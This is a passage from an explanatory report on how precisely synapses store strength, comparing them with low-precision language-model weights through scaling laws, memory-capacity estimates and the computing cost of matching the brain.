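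These results show that hidden state exists and lasts minutes to hours. They don't show how many levels it has, and two or three levels would explain most of the results. Nobody has demonstrated a chain of variables in a single synapse with timescales from minutes to years, which Benna and Fusi's model would need for lifelong memory. The brain also has other ways to protect memories, including sparse activity and transfer to other brain areas, so the theory does not prove that individual synapses must have such a chain.

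### Counting the state of a learning synapse

The examples above differ widely in how much state they need beyond the visible strength.

| System | Visible strength | Total state per weight or synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Two-valued network, usual training | 1 bit | 97 bits |
| Two-valued network with 8-bit buffers | 1 bit | 9 bits |
| Cascade synapse, ten levels per strength | 1 bit | 4.3 bits |
| Chain of seven variables, eight levels each | 3 bits | 21 bits |

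The 97 bits are a poor guide to what a synapse needs, because Bonin's small networks learned almost as well with 9. The other figures are more plausible, but the last two describe models rather than measurements. If synapses have hidden state of this kind, the 4 or 5 bits estimated from spine volume are probably a lower bound on what a learning synapse can store. The true figure might be anywhere from one or two bits higher to several times as high.

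Some of the hidden state may be shared between synapses. A tagged synapse captures proteins from a supply that it shares with other synapses on the same neuron, and a variable shared by a thousand synapses adds almost nothing to the count for each. To measure hidden state, researchers would therefore have to find out which variables differ between neighbouring synapses, as well as how many levels those variables have.

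## Whether large numbers of weights make up for low precision

A network can make up for low precision with a modest number of extra weights if it learns using low-precision weights. In language models, about 1.3 to 1.7 weights of 3 or 4 bits can replace one 16-bit weight. Reaching 16-bit precision by averaging identical copies of a low-precision weight would take millions of copies. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has enough to use a few in place of each precise weight, but not millions.

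### What averaging would take

If n synapses have the same target strength and each misses it by an independent random amount, the error of their average is 1/√n times that of one synapse. Halving the error adds one bit of precision, so each extra bit takes four times as many synapses.

The table starts from 4 bits, the upper end of the estimate for CA1 synapses, and shows how many weights a brain could get from 100 trillion synapses by averaging them in groups.

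| Precision | Synapses per weight | Weights in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 | 100 trillion |
| 5 bits | 4 | 25 trillion |
| 6 bits | 16 | 6.3 trillion |
| 8 bits | 256 | 390 billion |
| 12 bits | 65,536 | 1.5 billion |
| 16 bits | 16.8 million | 6 million |

At 16 bits, one weight would require all the synapses of about 1,700 neurons, and the whole brain would have 6 million weights. Even the smallest language models in the experiments below have 30 million weights.

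Even small groups of copies of the same synapse are unlikely. Only a small minority of the connections that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped in mouse visual cortex had exactly two synapses. Several neurons that carry the same signal could act as copies of one another, but they often share noise too, and averaging does not remove shared noise. The brain therefore can't be getting 16-bit strengths by averaging. Either it doesn't need them, or its synapses make up for one another's errors more efficiently.

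A few low-precision weights can together represent a precise value if each one corrects the error left by the one before. Four 4-bit weights can represent a 16-bit number this way, whereas averaging weights with independent errors would take about 16.8 million to reach the same precision. This works for rounding because the first weight's error is fixed, so the second can cancel it. An error that keeps changing, like the drift of a synapse, would soon undo the correction. Training a network with coarse weights also lets them compensate for one another's errors, because it adjusts each weight with the other weights' errors present.

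### The exchange rate in language models

Researchers measure how well extra weights compensate by fitting scaling laws. These are formulas that predict a model's loss from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. The standard form is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and the other letters are fitted constants.

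Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that a model with N weights of P bits performs about as well as a full-precision model with

effective count = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

weights. The constant γ measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding, and their fit gave 2.67. For a model with 1 billion 4-bit weights, P/γ is 4/2.67 = 1.50 and e^(−1.50) is 0.22, so the effective count is 0.78 billion. Matching 1 billion full-precision weights would therefore take 1/0.78 = 1.29 billion 4-bit ones.

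Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, fitted the same formula to larger models, with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights. They got 3.71 for evenly spaced values and 3.32 for k-means quantization, which places the values where the weights cluster. The table shows what fraction of a full-precision weight one coarse weight is worth.

| Bits per weight | γ = 2.67 (Kumar) | γ = 3.32 (k-means) |
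|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 26% |
| 2 | 53% | 45% |
| 3 | 67% | 59% |
| 4 | 78% | 70% |
| 8 | 95% | 91% |

The figures in the first column are uncertain. Kumar and colleagues tested weights only down to 3 bits, so the figures for 1 and 2 bits are extrapolations. Including the offset in the exponent of their full formula lowers the 4-bit figure to about 70%. They warn that the constants depend on the architecture and the data, and most of their models had between 30 and 220 million weights.

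*Compression Scaling Laws* (2025), which uses a different fit, reports that 4-bit weights are close to lossless and that moving from 4 bits to 1 roughly halves the memory a model needs for the same loss. Each 1-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 4-bit weight, so about two of them replace one, similar to the 2.5 to 2.7 implied by the table. In a perceptron memorizing random patterns, about 2.4 two-valued weights store as much as one weight of unlimited precision. The resemblance may be a coincidence because that task differs from predicting text, but all these rates are millions of times better than averaging.

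### From rounding errors to synaptic noise

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, found that Kumar's formula fits poorly at higher bit-widths. They replaced the number of bits in the formula with the number format's error in representing random values drawn from a bell curve. This roughly halved the formula's own error, and the same approach worked for networks with many weights set to zero.

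They also found that random noise has almost the same effect on the effective count as rounding errors of the same size, so the law can also apply to synapses, whose imprecision looks more like noise than rounding. At the 3 to 4 bits estimated for CA1, one synapse would count as about 60% to 78% of a precise weight, so it would take 1.3 to 1.7 synapses to replace one precise weight.

This estimate may be too pessimistic because of the type of noise in synapses. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple prediction problem, that errors of a fixed size reduce the effective number of weights, while errors proportional to each value do not. Both types of error make the training data less useful and add some loss. In CA1, pairs of small spines matched as closely, relative to their size, as pairs of large ones, so synaptic errors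 seem closer to proportional. It is not known whether the theorem holds for deep networks.

The brain's signals are also unreliable, however, so the rate for coarse weights alone probably understates how many synapses it needs. Kumar and colleagues found that coarse activations reduce a network's effective number of weights separately from coarse weights, and that the reductions multiply. With weights, activations and attention all below 4 bits, they expect a model to need more than four times as many weights to keep the same loss.

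### Errors that more weights do not remove

All the formulas so far imply that enough extra weights can cancel any loss from rounding. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the loss remains no matter how large the model is or how long it trains.

In an example with a single weight, the best value is 0.25, but the network can use only whole numbers. The loss is the squared distance from 0.25, so the best whole number is 0, with a loss of 1/16. If the latent (unrounded) weight starts at 0.5, it rounds up to 1, and the gradient pushes it down. It then rounds to 0, and the gradient pushes it up a third as strongly, so it takes three steps to return to 0.5. The rounded weight therefore cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0. The average loss is 3/16, three times the lowest possible, and smaller training steps don't end the cycle.

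Kim and colleagues added a constant loss of this kind to an earlier law and tested it on runs they had not used for fitting. The squared prediction error fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 11. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that 7 to 8 bits would be best for training at any computing budget. Under the new law, the best precision rises with the budget, because the other sources of loss keep shrinking while the constant loss remains.

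The floor seems to be low, however. In a model with 430 million weights, the best 4-bit recipe raised the loss by 1.1% in total, so under this law the floor can't be higher than that. The largest model in the experiments had 900 million weights, too few to show the floor directly. The floor also comes from the training process, so synapses that learn by different rules could have a higher floor or none.

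### The best precision for a fixed amount of memory

Maskey and colleagues compared three models whose weights take up about the same memory, 7.8 gigabytes. The table shows their scores on four of the 12 tests.

| Test | 4 billion weights, 16 bits | 12 billion weights, 4 bits | 31 billion weights, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
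| Programming (MBPP) | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |

The 4-bit and 1-bit models both beat the 16-bit model on all 12 tests, and the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine. This is roughly what the scaling law predicts. Counting the bits needed for scales, the effective weight count is 4.0 billion for the 16-bit model and 8.7 and 9.7 billion for the two coarser ones, so those two should perform similarly and well ahead of the 16-bit model.

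The tests are better evidence than the law, because the law's form guarantees that the lowest precision gives the highest effective count per bit of memory. That ratio is (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, which falls as P rises, whatever the value of γ. Taken literally, the formula implies that a hundredth of a bit per weight is better than one bit.

The comparison also holds only memory fixed. The 31-billion-weight model does about eight times as much arithmetic per token as the 4-billion-weight model, and took correspondingly more computation to train. Having more weights helped more than having more precise ones here because memory was the limited resource, much as many small synapses can store more than a few large ones in the same volume of tissue.

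Earlier studies disagreed about how much very coarse weights harm a model. Some found almost no harm with one-bit or three-valued weights, while Kumar and colleagues found substantial harm below about 6 bits. Maskey and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies' methods. Both sides relied mainly on loss or on the probabilities a model assigns to given words, and seldom tested the text it generates. Kumar and colleagues also used evenly spaced values without a separate scale for each small block of weights, which makes coarse weights perform worse than they need to.

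The choice of values may also explain why Zhang and colleagues concluded that extra weights alone do little to improve a 1-bit model under the rounding rule they tested, since extra weights can compensate for low precision only if training can make use of them. In experiments by Maskey and colleagues, 1-bit training with a similar rule often broke down early unless they first subtracted the average weight, whereas k-means training stayed stable.

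The best precision for weights also depends on the precision of other parts of the network. *QuEST* (2025) quantized both weights and activations and found the best trade-off at about 4 bits. When Panferov and colleagues quantized only the weights, 2 bits was best.

### Training data per weight

Coarse weights do less harm in a model that has learned little relative to its size. Kumar and colleagues rounded finished models and found that the added loss follows

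added loss = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where C is a constant and P is the number of bits after rounding. By this formula, training on ten times as much text makes the damage 3.2 times as large. Ten times as many weights, trained on the same text, make it 2.2 times smaller, and each extra bit makes it 5.4 times smaller. In their smallest models, more training eventually made the rounded version worse. They suggest that a model trained for longer packs more information into its weights, so the same error destroys more of it. Three different rounding methods gave the same pattern.

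A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per weight, and Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 per weight. A 30-year-old who had heard or read 30,000 words a day would have taken in 330 million words, or about three millionths of a word for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

Words are only a small part of what the senses take in. A common estimate is that each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. By age 30, a person has been awake for about 630 million seconds, so the eyes have sent roughly 13 quadrillion bits, or 130 per synapse. A token of ordinary text is about 32 bits uncompressed, so this equals about four tokens per synapse. Most visual input is highly repetitive, so even this figure is an overestimate.

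On either count, the brain has less data per weight than an efficiently trained language model, and far less than Llama-3-8B. This suggests it should tolerate coarse synapses well. But the formula describes the effect of rounding small language models after training, and applying it to a brain is a huge extrapolation. Genes also shape many connections before any experience, and the brain may reuse experiences by replaying them during sleep.

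The brain receives little data per synapse, which suggests another reason for having so many. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, and an animal has only one lifetime to learn in. The brain might therefore need trillions of spare synapses even if each one were perfectly precise.

### How much of a weight's precision stores information

Language models store far fewer bits in each weight than its format allows. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and tested how many facts the models could retrieve. The models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and only after training on each fact around 1,000 times. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized, and found that they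 stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised this capacity by less than a tenth.

A 16-bit weight therefore uses between an eighth and a quarter of its bits for memory, but not all of the rest are spare. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge to about 0.7 bits per weight, even though a 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern, in which rounding after training easily damages a model that is close to full.

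These figures also imply a limit on how well extra weights can make up for low precision. A 1-bit weight can hold at most one bit, so it takes at least 3.6 of them to memorize as much as one 16-bit weight. To predict text with the same loss, a network needs about two to four 1-bit weights for each 16-bit weight, depending on the study. The number needed therefore depends partly on how much the network has to memorize.

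### How much a person remembers

The corresponding figures for people are much less certain. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Thomas Landauer (1986) estimated that people retained only about one or two bits per second from reading text, looking at pictures and similar tasks. At that rate, 70 years with 16 waking hours a day, or 1.5 billion seconds, would give 1.5 to 3 billion bits. Allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated a lifetime total of about a billion bits.

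Another way to make the estimate is to start from a language model. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, would probably still work well if compressed to about 100 gigabytes. If a person knows a hundredth as much as GPT-3 stores about the same subjects, from vocabulary to celebrity gossip, that knowledge would amount to one gigabyte, or roughly 10 billion bits. If it takes up a tenth of the cortex and the rest is equally full, the total is about 100 billion bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, GPT-3 would hold at most 350 billion bits, and the estimate for a person would drop to 35 billion.

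| Estimate | Total bits | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 1 billion | 0.00001 |
| Comparison with GPT-3 | 100 billion | 0.001 |
| Generous upper limit | 1 trillion | 0.01 |
| 24 distinguishable sizes per synapse | 460 trillion | 4.6 |

The first three totals are estimates, not measurements. The hundredth and the tenth in the comparison with GPT-3 are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. Landauer's tests covered only what people could recognize or report, which leaves out most of what they learn about moving, seeing and hearing. Exceptional memories are also hard to reconcile with the lower estimates. Kim Peek, a savant, reportedly knew at least 9,000 books by heart. At 100,000 words per book and 10 bits per word, that is 9 billion bits, nine times Landauer's total for everything a person remembers. The limit of a trillion bits is high enough to allow for such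 cases, but it is also a guess.

Storing even a trillion bits would use only about 0.2% of what synapse sizes could hold, so the low precision of synapses probably doesn't limit human memory.

The brain may still need more than a hundredth of its synapses. An artificial network can use one set of weights to detect edges everywhere in an image, while the visual cortex has to learn to detect them separately for each part of the visual field. The brain therefore needs synapses for every copy of knowledge that a compressed total includes only once. Synapses also carry out computations, so one remembered fact may need many of them if it is used in many different thoughts. And a brain that is still learning may need synapses for guesses that experience has not yet confirmed. Any of these could explain the surplus even if low precision plays no part.

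### When more neurons stop helping

Training lets an artificial network adapt to its coarse weights. *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (Hendler, Segev and Shamir, 2026) studied the effect of random weight errors that learning has not corrected, which it calls coarse-tuning. It found that beyond a certain point, extra neurons can't make up for these errors.

In their model, N neurons respond to two stimuli, a target and a distractor. Each trial presents both in random order, and a readout neuron has to identify which came first. It multiplies the difference between each neuron's two responses by a weight, adds up the results and chooses based on the sign of the total. The responses vary randomly from trial to trial, and this noise has a correlation of c between any two neurons. Neurons also differ in how strongly they prefer the target.

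The simplest readout gives every neuron the same weight. Shared noise doesn't average out, so with c = 0.1 this readout improves little beyond a few dozen neurons. The best readout uses the differences between neurons to cancel the shared noise and keeps improving as neurons are added, but it needs a weight tailored to each neuron.

Hendler and colleagues then added a random error to each weight. For large N, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best readout becomes approximately

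s / √((1 − c)/N + κ² × N^x)

Here s measures how much the neurons' preferences differ relative to their noise, κ sets the size of the errors, and x sets how they change with the number of neurons. Coarse-tuning is weak if x = −1, moderate if x is between −1 and 0, and strong if x = 0. The table uses s = 1, c = 0.1 and κ = 0.5.

| Neurons | No errors | Weak | Moderate (x = −0.5) | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
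| 100 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 29.5 | 10.7 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 105 | 93.3 | 19.6 | 2.00 |

Under strong coarse-tuning, the ratio never rises above s/κ = 2, however many neurons the readout has. At a ratio of 2, the readout is wrong on 2.3% of trials.

More processing doesn't remove this limit. A second layer could in principle combine many imperfect readouts, but its own weights would have the same kind of errors. Connections within a layer can amplify the signal, but the next readout still needs well-tuned weights to extract it.

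Under strong coarse-tuning, adding up the neurons' responses with equal weights can work as well as the best readout. If the average preference for the target is as large as the spread between neurons, equal weights with the same errors reach a ratio of 1.69 in the example. If the average is more than about 1.2 times the spread, equal weights do better. A brain with such tuning would gain little from a complicated pattern of weights, and homeostatic plasticity, which keeps a neuron's inputs within a normal range, could produce the simple one.

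The main question is whether real synapses are in this regime. As the number of inputs, N, grows, the tuned part of each weight in the model shrinks as 1/N, but under strong coarse-tuning the random part shrinks only as 1/√N. With 10,000 inputs and κ = 0.5, the random part is 50 times as large as the tuned part.

Synapses in CA1 look far more precise than that. If their scatter of 8% to 17% were the only error, and stayed the same for any number of inputs, coarse-tuning would lower the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 2%, and extra neurons would keep helping. But two synapses that match closely can both be far from the best value for a task, and drift adds further error.

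Hendler and colleagues have another reason to favour the strong regime. In their model, weak or moderate errors would make the neurons in the next layer respond more and more alike as the population grows, whereas real neurons respond very differently from one another. This argument assumes that every neuron in that layer has the same tuned weights, so only random errors can make them differ. Real neurons may respond differently because they have learned to do different things.

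The model also leaves out learning. It treats the random errors as what remains once learning and drift have reached a balance, and it assumes they are independent. In an artificial network, training can set some weights to offset the errors in others. Synapses could do the same if learning corrected the neuron's total output faster than drift disturbed it, and the remaining errors would then no longer be independent. The benefit of adding neurons would depend on the error left in each neuron's total output, which can't be determined from measurements of single synapses.

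## What coarse synapses imply for the computing cost of matching the brain

Coarse synapses only modestly reduce the estimated computing resources needed to match the brain. Using 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones cuts the memory for a brain-sized set of weights to a quarter and the computation for each multiplication to as little as a sixteenth. But plausible estimates of the computing power required differ by a factor of 10,000, mostly for reasons unrelated to precision.

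### From synapses to operations per second

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

An operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The table gives the ranges used in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts.

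| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 (100 trillion) | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Many older estimates assumed far higher firing rates, often around 100 spikes per second. The brain's limited energy supply makes such rates very unlikely. According to one calculation that Carlsmith cites, if neurons in the cortex averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

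The low figure of one operation per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the model only needs to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying. The high figure allows for more complex behavior. One estimate includes 40 operations to model how the response to a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning.

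A simulation also has to calculate when each neuron fires. For 100 billion neurons, this takes about 10^13 operations per second with the simple units of artificial networks, and about 10^17 with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary, so including these calculations doesn't widen the range. But an artificial network trained to imitate a very detailed model of one cortical neuron needs about 10 million operations per millisecond, or 10^21 per second for a whole brain.

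Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are required below 10%. Both figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. They are also estimates of what would be enough, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need fewer operations.

Estimates that don't count synapses are at least as uncertain. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes estimates that scale up from the retina, whose function researchers understand relatively well. Scaling up an early estimate of the retina's computation gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain, while scaling up from recent artificial networks that predict the retina's output gives 10^16 to 10^20.

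### How much a synapse does with each spike

A synapse might do much more than add a fixed amount to a voltage. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, suggests that a synapse's response could depend on its recent spikes, the chemicals around it and the receptors active at the time, which would make it a small machine with dozens of internal states. His best guess is 10 to 100 operations per spike. Thousands would be very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy.

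Recording which of 36 states a synapse is in takes only 5.2 bits of memory, about as many as the highest estimates from spine volume. Working out the next state takes operations, but with so few states a program could look up many of the answers in a table instead of calculating them.

How often a synapse runs a process matters as much as how complex the process is. A process that takes 1,000 operations but runs once an hour adds only about 0.3 operations per second to a synapse's total. The calculations that could raise the estimate are those a synapse performs at every spike. One candidate from Marblestone's interviews is setting the temporary markers used by some learning rules, which happens immediately even though the markers affect the synapse much later.

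Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits of precision would be adequate. That is more than the 4.7 bits Bartol and colleagues reported, and slightly more than the 6 to 7 bits another source suggests for a neuron's voltage. The guess doesn't affect the range of 10^13 to 10^17, because an 8-bit addition and a 32-bit addition each count as one operation. Evidence that synapses are coarser or finer would change the resources each operation needs, but not the number of operations.

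### What lower precision saves

With 100 trillion synapses, each bit of precision takes 12.5 terabytes of memory.

| Bits per synapse | Memory for 100 trillion synapses |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50 terabytes |
| 4.1 (entropy of sizes in CA1) | 51 terabytes |
| 4.7 (26 distinguishable sizes) | 59 terabytes |
| 8 | 100 terabytes |
| 16 | 200 terabytes |

The more cautious estimates of 2.6 to 3.5 bits per synapse, which allow for errors in telling synapse sizes apart, would reduce the total to between 33 and 44 terabytes. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, every total is ten times as large. Even with only 100 trillion synapses, 4-bit weights would take up over 30 times as much memory as the weights of the language model Kimi K3.

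The saving in arithmetic depends on the operation. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the work needed for a multiplication doesn't grow in proportion to the number of bits. A basic circuit for multiplying whole numbers combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 steps for 16-bit numbers and 4 × 4 = 16 for 4-bit ones. The saving is therefore 16-fold if both the weights and the signals have 4 bits, but only fourfold if the signals stay at 16. For additions, the saving is at most fourfold, and usually less, because a running total needs more bits than the weights added to it.

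So moving from 16 bits to 4 reduces the computing resources needed for the arithmetic by a factor of 4 to 16. Carlsmith already assumes 8 bits, and moving from 8 to 4 would save only a factor of two to four. By comparison, the number of synapses and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of 10, and the number of operations per spike by a factor of 100.

The brain may also need more synapses because they are coarse. The scaling laws in the previous section suggest that 1.3 to 1.7 synapses are equivalent to one precise weight. On that basis, 59 to 77 trillion 16-bit weights could replace 100 trillion synapses. This would save up to 41% of the operations. But the 16-bit weights would need 118 to 154 terabytes of memory, two to three times as much as the coarse weights they replaced, so coarse weights would be the better choice when memory is limited.

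### Recording which neurons connect

A list of synaptic strengths can't be used without a record of which neurons each synapse joins. An artificial network usually doesn't need a separate record, because its weights sit in a table where the row and column identify the two units each weight connects. The brain's connections are too irregular and sparse for a single table, since almost every entry would be empty.

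Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculated how much memory an explicit list of synapses would need. Telling 86 billion neurons apart takes 37 bits, which rounds up to 5 bytes. Each entry stores the sending and receiving neurons, plus 2 bytes on each side to identify the contact point, for a total of 14 bytes. Grouping the synapses by sending neuron avoids repeating the sender's number and reduces the total to 9 bytes per synapse. A working network doesn't need to number the contact points either, so 5 bytes would be enough.

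The table adds these records to the weights of 100 trillion synapses. The last column gives the number of accelerators, or specialized AI processors, needed to hold everything if each had 288 gigabytes of memory, the most of any of the 170 systems in Olin-Ammentorp's review.

| What the machine stores | Terabytes | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights only | 50 | 174 |
| 16-bit weights only | 200 | 695 |
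| 4-bit weights and receiving neurons | 550 | 1,910 |
| 16-bit weights and receiving neurons | 700 | 2,431 |
| 4-bit weights and Nowinski's 9-byte records | 950 | 3,299 |
| 4-bit weights and Nowinski's 14-byte records | 1,450 | 5,035 |

When the list also identifies the receiving neurons, using 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones saves only 21% of the memory. An older estimate that Carlsmith cites similarly uses 15 bytes to identify each synapse and 1 byte for its state.

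Nowinski's own totals for the brain are different because they are half the product of the number of neurons and the synapses per neuron, on the grounds that each synapse belongs to two neurons. Halving is correct if the number per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses. But the total would be half the true number if the number per neuron came from dividing all the synapses in a piece of tissue by the neurons there, as appears to be the case for one of the counts behind the study.

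A more compact code could shrink the list considerably. If each neuron connected to 1,000 of 80,000 neighbours, recording which ones would take about 7.8 bits per synapse, and the connections and 4-bit weights would fit into about 147 terabytes. But the machine would have to decode the list as it ran, and real neurons also connect to distant neurons.

The list of addresses is needed mainly to copy a particular brain. A machine that only has to perform as well as a brain could use regular connections, as language models do, and store no addresses.

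### Whether a synaptic event is a multiplication

One influential argument treats the brain as a low-precision AI processor. When a spike arrives, a synapse scales the signal by its stored strength, adds the result to the neuron's voltage and sometimes adjusts the strength. A weight in an artificial network goes through the same steps during training. On this view, the brain performs about 10^14 to 10^15 low-precision multiply-and-add operations per second. Chip designers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and 4, so engineering seems to be approaching the low precision that evolved in synapses.

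Two reviews directly compare synapses with 4-bit weights. Gros expects that findings about quantized artificial networks should transfer readily to the brain. Olin-Ammentorp draws the same parallel but doesn't conclude that matching the brain would take few resources, and estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 processors fall short of the lower figure, although some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approach or exceed it. The remaining gaps are in memory and learning, where Olin-Ammentorp thinks ideas from biology could help more than more efficient multiplications.

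The convergence on about 4 bits is some evidence, though weak, that this precision is best for both brains and artificial networks. Engineers reduce precision to save memory and energy, which are also scarce in the brain. But hardware formats tend to use bit widths that are powers of two, and in experiments that held memory fixed, some networks with 1-bit or 2-bit weights did as well as or better than those with 4-bit weights. Chips may therefore end up with weights coarser than the brain's synapses.

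Critics object that a synaptic event need not be a useful multiplication. A processor can multiply any two numbers a programmer chooses, whereas a synapse can respond only to the signals that reach it, and does so noisily. Engineers can remove many weights from a trained network with little loss in performance, and the same may be true of neurons. Defenders reply that artificial networks also waste operations, such as multiplications by zero, and that engineers count those operations anyway.

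That reply is fair for comparing two kinds of hardware, but it doesn't help estimate how much computation a machine needs to match the brain. If nine tenths of a network's operations contribute nothing, a machine can match the network by doing only the remaining tenth.

The objection is stronger if synapses work in groups. In one model of dendrites, about ten neighbouring synapses must be active together to trigger a local spike, and any one such group is enough to affect the neuron. A program could reproduce this with yes-or-no logic, without multiplication. Ten synapses would also count as one connection, and the exact strength of each would hardly matter. It is unclear how much of the brain works this way, and the graded strengths found in hippocampal synapses suggest that the model leaves something out.

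### One graphics card or many thousands

By the most optimistic estimates, a single gaming computer could run a human-level system. With 10^14 synapses, a low firing rate and one operation per spike, the brain would perform 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8 × 10^13.

Supporters of this view add that a machine would need to reproduce only the brain's methods, not its cells. Emulators of old game consoles show how much less computing power this can take. The Super Nintendo's processor, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Rough imitations of the console ran well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, but in 2011 a programmer trying to reproduce its behaviour exactly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine. Memory might not be an obstacle either, if what a person has learned amounts to far less than the synapses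 could hold. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times each second.

The main objection is that such cards handle sparse connections badly. They reach full speed only when multiplying large tables of numbers with few empty entries. In the cortex, neighbouring neurons form at most a tenth of their possible connections, so a full table for 10^14 synapses would have at least 10^15 entries. Going through it 100 times per second takes 10^17 operations per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as processing only the spikes would take.

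A program could skip the empty entries, but it would then need the list of receiving neurons. Handling 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second would mean reading 55 to 550 terabytes per second, the bandwidth of 55 to 550 such cards. Holding the 550 terabytes of weights and addresses would take about 23,000 cards with 24 gigabytes each. The brain avoids this traffic because each synapse stores its strength where it uses it. Marblestone likewise expects that a conventional computer would need many extra operations to find and update values in a separate memory.

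Even a table of weights without gaps can leave most of a card's capacity unused. Multiplying the table by one set of inputs takes two operations per weight. At 4 bits per weight, that is four operations for every byte the card reads. The card can perform 83 in the same time, so it runs at about 5% of its capacity. With 16-bit weights it would run at just over 1%. Companies use more of the capacity by processing many users' requests together, so that the card reads each weight once and uses it many times. A system matching one person's brain could not do this, because a person has only one stream of experience. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain uses about 6 joules per spoken word and finds that language models now use less, but only because they process requests in batches.

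When a machine handles a single stream of inputs, as a brain does, coarse weights make it almost four times faster, because reading the weights takes up most of its running time. This speedup is probably the clearest practical benefit of low precision for such a system.

The objection rules out a direct simulation of the brain on one card, but not a different algorithm that suits the card better. Carlsmith regards handling sparse signals as an engineering problem that new chips could solve. The leading open models of 2026 don't prove that this will work at such a small scale, since Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of more than 60 of these cards.

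### Whether a machine could do better than the brain

If the brain has to work around the coarseness of its synapses, a digital machine could skip the workaround and save a lot of computation, but the savings would be smaller if coarse synapses are an efficient choice. Which is the case depends on whether the problem is how coarsely synapses store their strength or how unreliably they transmit signals.

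Coarse storage is hard to improve on, because a precise weight would replace fewer than two synapses and take up more memory than the synapses it replaces. The theory that many small synapses make the best use of brain volume also favours coarse storage, though for different reasons.

Unreliable transmission could leave much more room to save computation. At a release probability of 0.1, the standard deviation of a synapse's response is three times the mean. Reducing it to a tenth of the mean requires averaging over (3/0.1)² = 900 equally strong synapses that release independently. A digital machine can transmit the same value reliably through one connection. If much of the brain consists of neurons that repeat the same message to overcome noise, a machine could leave most of them out. Marblestone notes that much of neuroscience does treat groups of neurons as redundant representations of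 a few important quantities. However, if the 900 synapses carry different information, removing any of them loses some of that information. Nobody has measured how much of the brain falls into each category.

The brain can also make a synapse reliable by giving it more release sites. Most synapses have few, which suggests that reliability is usually not worth the extra energy and space. Carlsmith suspects that resource limits explain much of the noise, but also mentions evidence that noise can be useful. Even if it is, adding random noise to a digital simulation would take little computation.

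Energy use rises especially steeply with precision in a device that represents a signal by a number of particles. As with averaging over synapses, each extra bit takes four times as many particles and roughly four times the energy. An error of one part in 256 takes 65,536 particles, and an error of one part in 16 takes only 256. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore saves a factor of 256 in such a device, compared with a factor of four in a digital multiplier.

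Even so, the brain is unlikely to be close to the physical limit. A vesicle contains thousands of transmitter molecules, more than enough for 4 or 5 bits by this calculation, but the response to one spike is far less precise because vesicle release is random. The extra molecules may be needed to produce a strong enough signal.

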